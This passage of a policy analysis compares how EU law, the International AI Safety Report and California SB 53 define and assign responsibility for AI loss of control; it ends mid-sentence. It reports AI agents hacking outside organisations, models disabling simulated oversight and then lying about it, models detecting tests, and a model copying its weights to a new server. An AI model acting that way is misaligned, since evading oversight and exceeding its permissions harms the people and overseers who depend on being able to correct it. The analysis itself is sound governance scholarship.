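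The compute threshold also covers models that are no longer remarkable. A model trained inefficiently on 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023 is still above the threshold, although newer models are far better and it no longer has high-impact capabilities as defined in Article 3. Because that definition depends on the most advanced models of the day, the gap between it and the fixed threshold widens unless the European Commission adjusts the figure. The Commission has the power and the duty to do this when necessary, but its *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still has the original figure.

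A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but must prove from the model's capabilities that it presents none, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The full text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's AGORA database, lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact through its reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex does not explain how to weigh the criteria against each other.

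The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must include reasons and relevant facts. This procedure will probably work better for popular models than for obscure ones, because it is easy to see that a model has millions of users, but someone has to test a little-known model to discover that it is unusually good at hacking.

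### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires the provider of a model in this class to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must find another way to comply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the AI Act, states that such codes have limited legal effect and do not create a presumption that a signatory has complied with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, still considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier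 models.

Appendix 1 of the chapter explains how to identify systemic risks, starting from the five types of harm in Article 3(65). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives examples ranging from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. The provider lists risks of these types and checks each one for three "essential characteristics", which repeat the three conditions of the definition. Some "contributing characteristics" also inform the judgement, including how quickly the harm would happen, whether it would cascade, and whether anyone could reverse it. Irreversibility therefore makes a harm more likely to count as systemic, but it is not required.

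This exercise is not needed for four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code's definition of loss of control covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible sources include misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception, power-seeking, and a model's resistance to having its goals changed.

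The definition joins the three abilities with "or", so losing any one of them is enough. A model that does exactly what people want but that nobody can switch off would qualify. The word "reliably" lowers the bar further, because a model that obeys nine stop commands out of ten is not reliably under control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that the definition already covers everyday failures.

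The word "humans" could mean the developer or anyone. If thieves copy a model and run it on their own machines, they can shut that copy down but the developer no longer can. A company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download deliberately gives up the same ability. The drafters probably did not mean to treat every such release as a loss of control, but their wording does not rule it out.

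The definition describes a risk and helps a provider decide what to test for before release. An official responding to a possible incident, however, must decide whether people have lost control of a particular model. She would need to know how many failed commands make control unreliable and how long the failure must last, and the Code specifies neither.

### Who decides what is acceptable

For each of the four specified risks, the provider sets measurable tiers based on what the model can do. These must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The provider explains how it will use the tiers, with a safety margin, to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it is. As under the Seoul commitments, the provider chooses what level of risk is acceptable.

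But a signatory must now give the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The Code also assigns responsibility, at least within the company, by requiring each signatory to name executives who own the systemic risks and manage the response to serious incidents, and to have part of its board oversee them.

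In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, suggests a simpler test, which is that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. The Code is more permissive and allows a signatory to release a model with very dangerous capabilities if the signatory judges that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI justified releasing Astra this way after rating it Critical. The AI Office could disagree with such a judgement, but it would have to argue about evidence and safety margins because there is no public threshold to apply.

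Legal scholars have criticised the concept of systemic risk as vague and hastily added to the Act, and they object that it leaves the companies that create the risks to define them. A partial reply is that the chapter is meant to cover only 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement by its chairs and vice-chairs that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. Kaplow's reasoning about rules and standards supports this reply up to a point. With so few cases, a regulator may spend less by discussing each model with its provider than by writing a detailed rule for all of them, and these companies are large enough to afford lawyers to work out what the standard requires.

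The number may not stay that low, because each year better chips let more companies afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Knowing which companies the Act covers also doesn't settle when a risk becomes unacceptable. Fifteen providers could set fifteen different tiers for loss of control and all comply with the Code, until the AI Office objects to one of them.

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

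The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands.

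Article 55 only requires providers to report "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines, which run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Consequence | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
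| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If the incident continues, the provider updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The left-hand column does not include loss of control. If an agent ignores its operator for a day, harms nobody and then stops, it meets the Code's definition of loss of control, but the provider does not have to report a serious incident. If the agent also copies its weights to an outside server, the five-day reporting deadline applies. The Code therefore requires providers to assess loss of control beforehand as one of the four gravest risks, but to report it afterwards only if the event also involves a reportable harm.

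These deadlines suit an investigation but would be far too slow for an emergency. Five days is a long time if a system is spreading between computers. The Act also does not commit the AI Office to any particular step after receiving a report.

### What the Commission can do

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise model providers and enforce their duties, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. The Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore negotiates trade with the United States and also decides whether to fine American AI companies.

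If a provider breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under a regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page, the Commission may ask for access to the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model when it carries out an evaluation. It can also have the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The Seoul commitments give governments no comparable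 powers.

The same regulation contains the closest thing the AI Office has to an emergency power over models. When a risk of serious harm makes the matter urgent, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if it makes a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act. The regulation gives the example of an order to keep a model off the market. The ordinary procedure gives the provider at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, so interim measures could be much faster.

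A Commission order banning sales in Europe would help most with a dangerous model that is about to go on sale. It would help much less with agents already operating out of control, because it would not shut down a server in Texas. If a provider had done everything the Act requires and still lost control of its model, the Commission would also have no infringement on which to base the order.

The provider is therefore responsible for the risk, and the Commission supervises the provider. In an emergency, the Act relies on the provider to stop its own system and names no public body to take over if the provider fails to do so.

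### Where the model ends and the system begins

The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system built on it. An agent is a system, since it combines a model with instructions, tools and permissions. The distinction matters because different authorities supervise models and systems, and loss of control over an agent can come from either.

The 2026 Omnibus redrew the boundary. The original Act already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The amended *Article 75* makes the Office exclusively competent for them, with exceptions for certain regulated products, for critical infrastructure, and for some systems of police, border authorities and financial institutions. The division now looks like this:

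| Case | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| An agent built by the model's own developer | AI Office |
| An agent that another company builds on the same model | National authority |
| A safety component for a power grid, built by the model's developer | National authority |
| An AI system inside a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office, after a risk assessment under the Digital Services Act |

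This removes the boundary dispute for developers whose agents run on their own models, since the agent and the model now usually have the same supervisor. The dispute remains for anyone who builds on someone else's model. For example, a start-up in Lyon might sell an agent based on an American model, and the agent might begin deleting customers' files and resisting attempts to stop it. The case belongs to the AI Office if the fault is in the model, but to a French authority if the start-up gave the agent bad instructions or too many permissions. Finding the cause may take weeks of testing, and quite possibly both the model and the start-up's choices contributed.

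In such cases, the Act lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over the model when the authority's own work requires it. If the authority asks the AI Office to act on a system under the Office's exclusive supervision, the Office has four months to confirm that it will act or give its reasons for refusing. That is reasonable for deciding on a product investigation but too slow for a runaway agent, which could do all its damage within hours.

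The exception for critical infrastructure is also awkward, because responsibility for failures there is most likely to be split. These failures have the shortest reporting deadline in the Code because they could harm the most people. If a model fails in a power station, for example, its provider reports to the AI Office, while the national authority supervises the system running there.

Incident reports follow the same division. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), draft guidance on serious incidents, covers only Article 73, which applies to high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and not the reports that model providers must file under Article 55. The Omnibus has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so for now only the reporting duty for models matters in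 practice.

The Digital Services Act, an older EU law, uses "systemic risk" in another sense. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create, such as spreading illegal content or distorting elections. The law lists the kinds of risk it covers, and they need not be linked to advanced capabilities. A chatbot inside a search engine could raise both sorts of systemic risk by giving millions of people persuasive false advice about a vaccine.

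For such a chatbot, the assessment under the Digital Services Act comes first, and the AI Office can still investigate and punish a breach of the AI Act afterwards. Since the Commission enforces both laws in these cases, any dispute would be between its own departments, which ought to make it easier to resolve. But under the Omnibus, a department may use information obtained under the other law for its own enforcement only if the company agrees. One department might therefore have evidence that a model is dangerous that the other cannot use.

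### Models that nobody has released

The hardest boundary concerns what happens inside a laboratory, and the AI Office encountered it within weeks of gaining its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

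In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had hacked three other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found these insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests about security but did not name the recipients.

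All of these incidents happened during tests, and lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and an agent's break-in to a company's servers would hardly count as supply. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* points out that the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as something a provider does outside the laboratory to gather data, which does not describe an accidental escape.

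A Commission official, however, told Euronews that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier went slightly further in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, saying that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" against a provider whose loss of control affects the internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, maintain that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

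The text of the Act gives the Commission's position some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that arise from the development of their models as well as from their use. According to the recital on systemic risk, these risks can arise at any point in a model's life. Providers must also notify the Commission once they know that a model will cross the compute threshold, which would make little sense if an unfinished model were entirely outside the law. In any case, the exclusion for models not yet on the market would not apply if the model under test was already on sale in Europe.

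For a completely new model, though, the lawyers' reading is closer to the Act's wording. Even if a court accepted the Commission's reading, the Act would not apply until the model escaped, so the provider's duty to contain it would start only once containment had failed.

A company can also use a model internally for months, such as to write code or help train a successor, without selling it or testing it on outsiders. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model from the duties if it serves purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service to others and that do not affect people's rights. A provider and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether a model that writes most of a company's software is "essential" to its products. This matters for loss of control because an unreleased model may be both the most capable in the world and the one with the fewest outside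 observers.

On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel to discuss these events. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page calls them "incidents of loss of control of models", a description that has no legal effect but shows how officials see them. Bengio, Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped draft the Code's definition, sit on the panel, so the Commission can ask them what the definition was meant to cover.

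The AI Office has limited staff for this supervision. The AFP report put its staff at around 125, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* counted 40 who work on AI safety. Benifei called for more technical staff and operational independence for the Office. Legal powers may also not be enough to get access to a model in time. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

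By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not found any provider of a general-purpose model in breach of the Act or fined one. No court has yet had to decide whether the Act covers a model that escapes before its release.

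## The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus: no clear path to regaining control

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who helped draft the EU Code's definition of loss of control, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which defines the term differently. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit agreed to support a shared account of the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. For the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), he brought together 96 experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition that February.

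The Singapore Consensus uses the Report's definition with small changes. It came out of a meeting Singapore hosted in April 2025, where more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met to agree on priorities for safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) records the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) updated it in July 2026, after another meeting that May. Several people worked on both the Report and the Consensus. Sören Mindermann was scientific lead of the first Report and helped write both editions of the Consensus, and Bengio sat on their steering committees. The similar wording is therefore weaker evidence of agreement among experts than it looks.

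### Two tests in one report

The definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report covers "one or more general-purpose AI systems" that "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The loss-of-control chapter in the 2026 edition instead describes cases where systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The executive summary and glossary still use "no clear path", so the 2026 edition has two different tests. This may be an editing accident, because the chapter's list of what is new covers model behaviour but not the definition.

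The tests can give opposite answers, because one depends on what people know and the other on what recovery would take. Suppose an agent has spread to every data centre in a country, and engineers are sure they can remove it by switching off all the data centres for a week. They have a clear path, though a ruinous one, so only the cost test counts this as a loss of control. Suppose instead that an agent has copied itself to 400 servers and nobody knows how to stop it. On the third day, a technician discovers that every copy depends on the same cloud account, and she closes it. For the first two days there was no clear path, but recovery would have cost little, so only the clear-path test counts this as a loss of control.

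During an emergency, "no clear path" is the easier test to use, because an official can ask the engineers whether they have a plan they expect to work. She can't find out what recovery will cost until somebody knows how to achieve it. A year later, "extremely costly" is the easier test, because investigators can add up what recovery cost but may struggle to establish what was clear to whom at the time. Neither test includes a figure, so "extremely costly" could mean a billion dollars or a week without electricity.

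Gruetzemacher, who uses the cost test in his work on incident response, bases his whole scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", which affects who should be in charge. If recovery is possible but extremely costly, some body needs the authority to decide that it is worth the damage, for instance by ordering those data centres to shut down. If recovery is impossible, the only useful body to have put in charge was one that could have prevented the loss. Gruetzemacher notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction or catastrophe, though he expects it to lock in a worse future, ranging from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

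Both tests require the system to be outside *anyone's* control, so a stolen model that obeys the thieves is not a loss of control in the Report's sense, and neither is a published model that obeys its users. The EU Code leaves this question open. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* instead focuses on whether the developer can still predict and steer the system, so theft could count. The Report's choice seems better for assigning a responsible institution, because the police already deal with theft.

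### A malfunction in the Report, a systemic risk in EU law

The Report sorts risks into three classes. Malicious use covers scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures of a system to operate as its developer or user intended, including loss of control and more ordinary failures such as agents that produce faulty code. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society. In the 2026 edition, these are the effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. The 2025 edition had a longer list, including market concentration, environmental damage and the loss of privacy, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

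EU law also has a class of systemic risks, and the Code of Practice specifies four that every signatory must assess. All four are in other classes in the Report:

| Risk | Class in the 2026 Report | One of the Code's four specified systemic risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Yes |
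| Manipulation | Malicious use | Yes |
| Job losses | Systemic risk | No |
| Weaker human judgement | Systemic risk | No |

Read literally, the definitions behind the lists are close to opposites, so a risk that meets one will usually fail the other. The Report's glossary says systemic risks arise from changes in behaviour, organisations and society "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Job losses might still count under the Act because it refers to society as a whole, but a provider or regulator would have to show that they result from those capabilities in particular.

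Bengio and colleagues warn readers about the EU's usage of "systemic risks" in a note to the introduction and again in the glossary. The warnings will help careful readers of the Report, but they won't help much when the phrase appears in a briefing without them. If a minister asks which department handles systemic risks from AI, an adviser who has read the Report might suggest the employment and education ministries, while a lawyer who knows the AI Act would name the AI Office. Each answer would be correct under its own definition, but the adviser's would not cover loss of control.

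### Four ways to lose control

Tegmark and colleagues keep the words "no clear path" but refer to systems outside "human control". They include two ways control could be lost. An AI system may actively undermine it in pursuit of its own goals, or people may passively cede it to the system. Casper and Mindermann keep the same test and add two more ways. People may deliberately release highly autonomous agents, or AI systems may gradually gain influence over the economy, culture and government.

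Most people picture the active route when they think of loss of control, and researchers have produced simple versions of it in the laboratory. Some models that were given a goal to achieve "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. The 2026 Report's chapter on loss of control covers only this route. Bengio and colleagues think an actual loss of control requires three things at once: a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

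In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions because their competitors do or because they trust the results, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. No system has to resist them. For example, a bank's staff might still sign every loan but no longer be able to explain or overrule one. The 2026 Report discusses similar scenarios partly in its chapter on human autonomy, which it places under systemic risks. Passive loss of control is therefore closer to a systemic risk, while a system taking control counts as a malfunction.

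Some early evidence supports the first steps of the passive route. In one clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% after several months of working with AI support. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These individual effects are far less severe than a society losing control, and the Report calls the idea that such effects add up to something larger highly speculative. It adds that researchers have no empirical methods for detecting or measuring the combined effect.

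Deliberate release is the newest addition. Casper and Mindermann cite two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that existing agents can already pursue goals with high autonomy and earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They report credible fears among scientists that such agents could soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. The 2026 Report also considers why people might release an AI deliberately. Some would act out of malice, but others may believe humans should have less control over AI, or may be so attached to a chatbot that they want to free it.

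This last group exposes a gap in the Report's classes. Someone who releases an agent for what she considers ethical reasons does not intend harm, so the release isn't malicious use. If the agent then runs where nobody can stop it, as she built it to do, it hasn't malfunctioned either. A government that divided its work by the Report's classes could find that no institution was responsible for the case.

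For the gradual route, Casper and Mindermann cite Kulveit and colleagues (2025). *Signals in the Noise* summarises their argument that small improvements in AI could eventually be enough to disempower people, without any system seeking power, because each improvement erodes human influence over the institutions that run society. For instance, a government that raised most of its taxes from automated companies might become less responsive to its voters. Each change could look sensible to the people who made it.

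The four routes lead to different owners:

| Route | Invented example | Who could act first |
|---|---|---|
| Active | An agent disables the software that monitors it | Its developer |
| Passive | A bank can no longer check its own credit decisions | The bank and the financial regulator |
| Deliberate release | A hobbyist launches an agent that earns its own hosting fees | The hosting company, or the police if the release is a crime |
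| Gradual | Ministries, firms and newspapers come to depend on AI over 20 years | No single body |

The "no clear path" test also suits some of these cases better than others. The bank usually has a clear path, since it can hire and train people to check loans again, although this would be slow and expensive. On the gradual route, people could perhaps reverse any one change but not all of them together, and there may be no particular day when this became impossible. The test works best for the active route, where something happens at an identifiable time and engineers either know how to stop it or don't.

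### Who can tell that no path exists

Even on the active route, the definition does not specify who judges whether a path is clear. The developer knows the system best, but has a commercial incentive to keep believing in a path after others have given up. A ministry has less incentive to be optimistic, but may need weeks to get access to the model and find people who understand it. If the developer's engineers have a plan and the ministry's experts think it will fail, the definition does not determine which of them is right.

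The companies' own view may also become less reliable. Casper and Mindermann warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. An engineer who reports that the company can still shut a system down might then be relying on another AI system's output.

The definition has no time limit. Read literally, it would briefly cover many ordinary software failures, because there is no clear path to regaining control during the ten minutes in which engineers are looking for a bug. An official could instead wait to declare a loss of control until the engineers had run out of ideas, which might take days. *Signals in the Noise* treats loss of control as a matter of degree, in both its severity and how it develops over time. One policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called the term "poorly defined to date" and thought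 it covered a "very wide spectrum". In the loosest usage, a chatbot that bypasses one of its guardrails counts as a loss of control, which is very far from what Bengio and colleagues mean.

Even with a deadline and a named judge, the definition would have a more serious problem. A trigger is useful when it obliges someone to act while action can still help, but this one is met only when no helpful action is in sight. Suppose an agent starts on one server and doubles the number it occupies every six hours, and responders can take down at most 1,000 servers at once. For the first 54 hours, the agent is on 512 servers or fewer, so responders have a clear path and, under the definition, nobody has lost control. By hour 60 the agent is on 1,024 servers and the path has closed, so a duty to respond would begin only once nobody knew how to fulfil it.

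Simple arithmetic suggests acting much sooner. Let *p* be the probability that waiting will lead to a real loss of control, *L* the damage this would do, and *A* the cost of shutting everything down early. If an early shutdown would prevent the damage, it is worth its cost when

*pL* > *A*.

With *L* at $200 billion and *A* at $1 billion, an official should act once *p* exceeds 0.5%. A situation with a 99% chance of recovery would pass that threshold, yet nobody would describe it as having no clear path to regaining control. The level of certainty that suits a definition of loss of control is therefore far too high for an emergency trigger. The calculation doesn't show how to estimate *p*, however, and officials who shut down data centres at every small chance of disaster would soon lose public support.

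Warning signs are also hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until a model is in use. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that the results were not reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Report adds that researchers do not understand well how capabilities combine, so even if governments agreed on thresholds, it would be difficult to tell when a model had crossed them.

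*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates 19 studies on how well they measure eight properties, such as deception and self-replication, and finds none whose results can confidently be extended to real-world use. For the most dangerous properties, responsible researchers may never produce such results, because they can't release a model onto the internet to find out whether it will spread. The review also warns that the most severe incidents may not be "detectable, attributable, or recoverable from". If an incident goes undetected, the institution responsible won't know to act, and if nobody can attribute it, officials may not know which company to call.

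This does not rule out early triggers. Casper and Mindermann point to recent experiments that measure single components of the risk, such as whether a model can copy itself or resist a shutdown under stated conditions. They caution that such results are not evidence that present systems can cause a full loss of control. A regulator could still use them, because testers can observe before a release whether a model copies itself to a rented server without help, and two testers who run the same experiment should mostly agree on the answer. The Report's third condition, the setting, may be even easier to check. An inspector can establish whether a system has access to a power grid or permission to open accounts and move money without determining what the system is inclined to do.

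### What the documents conclude about present systems

All four editions find that present systems cannot cause a loss of control. The 2025 Report, as quoted by Tegmark and colleagues, described a broad consensus that they lacked the capabilities and wide disagreement about the next several years. The 2026 Report reaches the same conclusion from newer evidence that agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Models also could not reliably complete some of the steps needed to replicate themselves, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. In one laboratory study, though, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to a new server when it had the chance.

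The July 2026 Consensus offers no newer evidence for its statement that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control." It repeats that sentence word for word from the May 2025 edition and still cites the January 2025 Report. Casper and Mindermann updated much of the surrounding text, including the material on autonomous agents that cover their own costs, but the finding is still based on models from 2024.

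The 2026 Report's evidence is also becoming out of date, since it covers work published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues wrote then that agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. Success half the time is a lower standard than reliability, but the difference between the two figures is too large for that to explain all of it. The Report also predates the joint attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Its finding that current systems lack the capabilities is therefore a judgement about the models of 2025.

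*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, covers only systems released up to mid-2025. It calls loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports the concern but has serious weaknesses, not that the risk is small. It contradicts the Report on situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The review finds it "weakly implausible" that models have this property, whereas Bengio and colleagues write in the Report that leading models are starting to show it reliably in experiments. The Report is more convincing here, because outside evaluators and developers have both run into the problem in practice, and the review's result for this property, by its own account, depends heavily on how strictly the studies are scored.

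### A scientific definition and a legal one

Neither document assigns anyone a duty. The Report makes no specific policy recommendations. Its glossary defines a risk register as a list of risks with their owners and plans for reducing them, but the Report does not fill one in. It leaves policymakers to decide whether to set rules on the access and permissions AI systems get in particular settings. Casper and Mindermann likewise put policy research out of scope and describe the Consensus as "not a policy document".

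They still come closer to the question of ownership. In a summary for policymakers, they ask researchers to define "clear, operationalizable red lines" for the capabilities and tendencies that undermine control, but the section they refer to, 1.4, discusses the risk without drawing any such line. They also want outside authorities to know when a company's internal use of a model crosses a regulatory threshold. This would help the AI Office with unreleased models, but the summary does not specify which authorities should be told or what they should do with the information.

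A companion report on agents, published with the 2026 edition, finds that responsibility for managing their risks is spread across developers, the businesses that deploy agents, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that none of them can guarantee safety alone. In the case of the hobbyist's agent, one company trained the model, volunteers wrote the software that turned it into an agent, another company rents out the server, and the hobbyist started it. Either company might be able to stop the agent, but each can reasonably expect the other to do it.

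The companion report's ten principles, which include interruptibility (the ability to stop a running agent) and traceable identity, could help divide up the work. A legislature could require cloud providers to cut off an agent on request and developers to make agents identifiable. Casper and Mindermann do not propose this, but they argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

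It may be unfair to expect more than this from scientists. A definition in a review of evidence has to group related studies and can be vague at the edges without harming anyone, whereas a legal definition has to tell a company or an official what to do on a particular day. Tegmark and colleagues say their glossary only fixes how they use certain terms, and they don't claim their definitions are better than the alternatives. Loss of control is not in that glossary, but the same modest approach would suit it. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement by Bengio's research institute, the Report was inspired by the UN's climate panel, which assesses what different amounts of warming would do and leaves it to governments to choose a limit.

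Bengio's work supports this defence. When he and other experts drafted the EU Code for companies, they did not copy the Report's definition. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) sets the two definitions side by side. Before anything has gone wrong, a company can test whether it can direct, modify or shut down a model. The drafters apparently thought that rules needed different wording from a scientific review.

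Governments could write a limit of 1.5 or 2 degrees into a climate treaty because scientists had given them an objective measure, temperature. Loss of control has no such measure, so a government that wants a limit has to devise the scale as well as set the limit. People who need a working definition use the scientific one, as Gruetzemacher did, because there are few alternatives. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that neither AI research nor other safety-critical industries offered enough support for a common definition that people could widely act on.

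Someone also has to update the definition as the science changes, and the current arrangement for this is temporary. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the Report's secretariat until the participating countries found a suitable long-term international home. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute still worked on the second edition, together with Mila. The British minister signed its foreword in February 2026 on behalf of the science and technology ministry, which no longer exists.

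## United States laws: catastrophe defined by deaths and dollars

The scientists left it to governments to set a limit, and California did so in September 2025. Its frontier AI law defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same thresholds. All three states also require companies to report serious incidents to a designated office.

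Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

### The definition in SB 53

The enacted text, which the policy database reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above either number. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

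- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that helps with a weapon is usually being misused, and one that evades control is usually malfunctioning. A crime that a model commits unsupervised can be either, because the test is whether anybody was overseeing the model, regardless of intent. An official can therefore decide that the law applies without first establishing intent.

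The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. Falls in share prices don't count towards the billion dollars. The thresholds for deaths and dollars are both far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If a smaller model helps someone kill 60 people, California encourages but doesn't require its developer to report this. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

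### Forecasting a catastrophe

The death and dollar figures define which risks a company must look for before any harm occurs. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, set their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and follow the framework. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes the kind of promise that companies made at Seoul legally enforceable, although a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

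The law fixes how bad the harm must be but not how likely. Suppose a company estimates a 1% chance that one model will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and a 90% chance that another will contribute to one that kills 40. The expected deaths are

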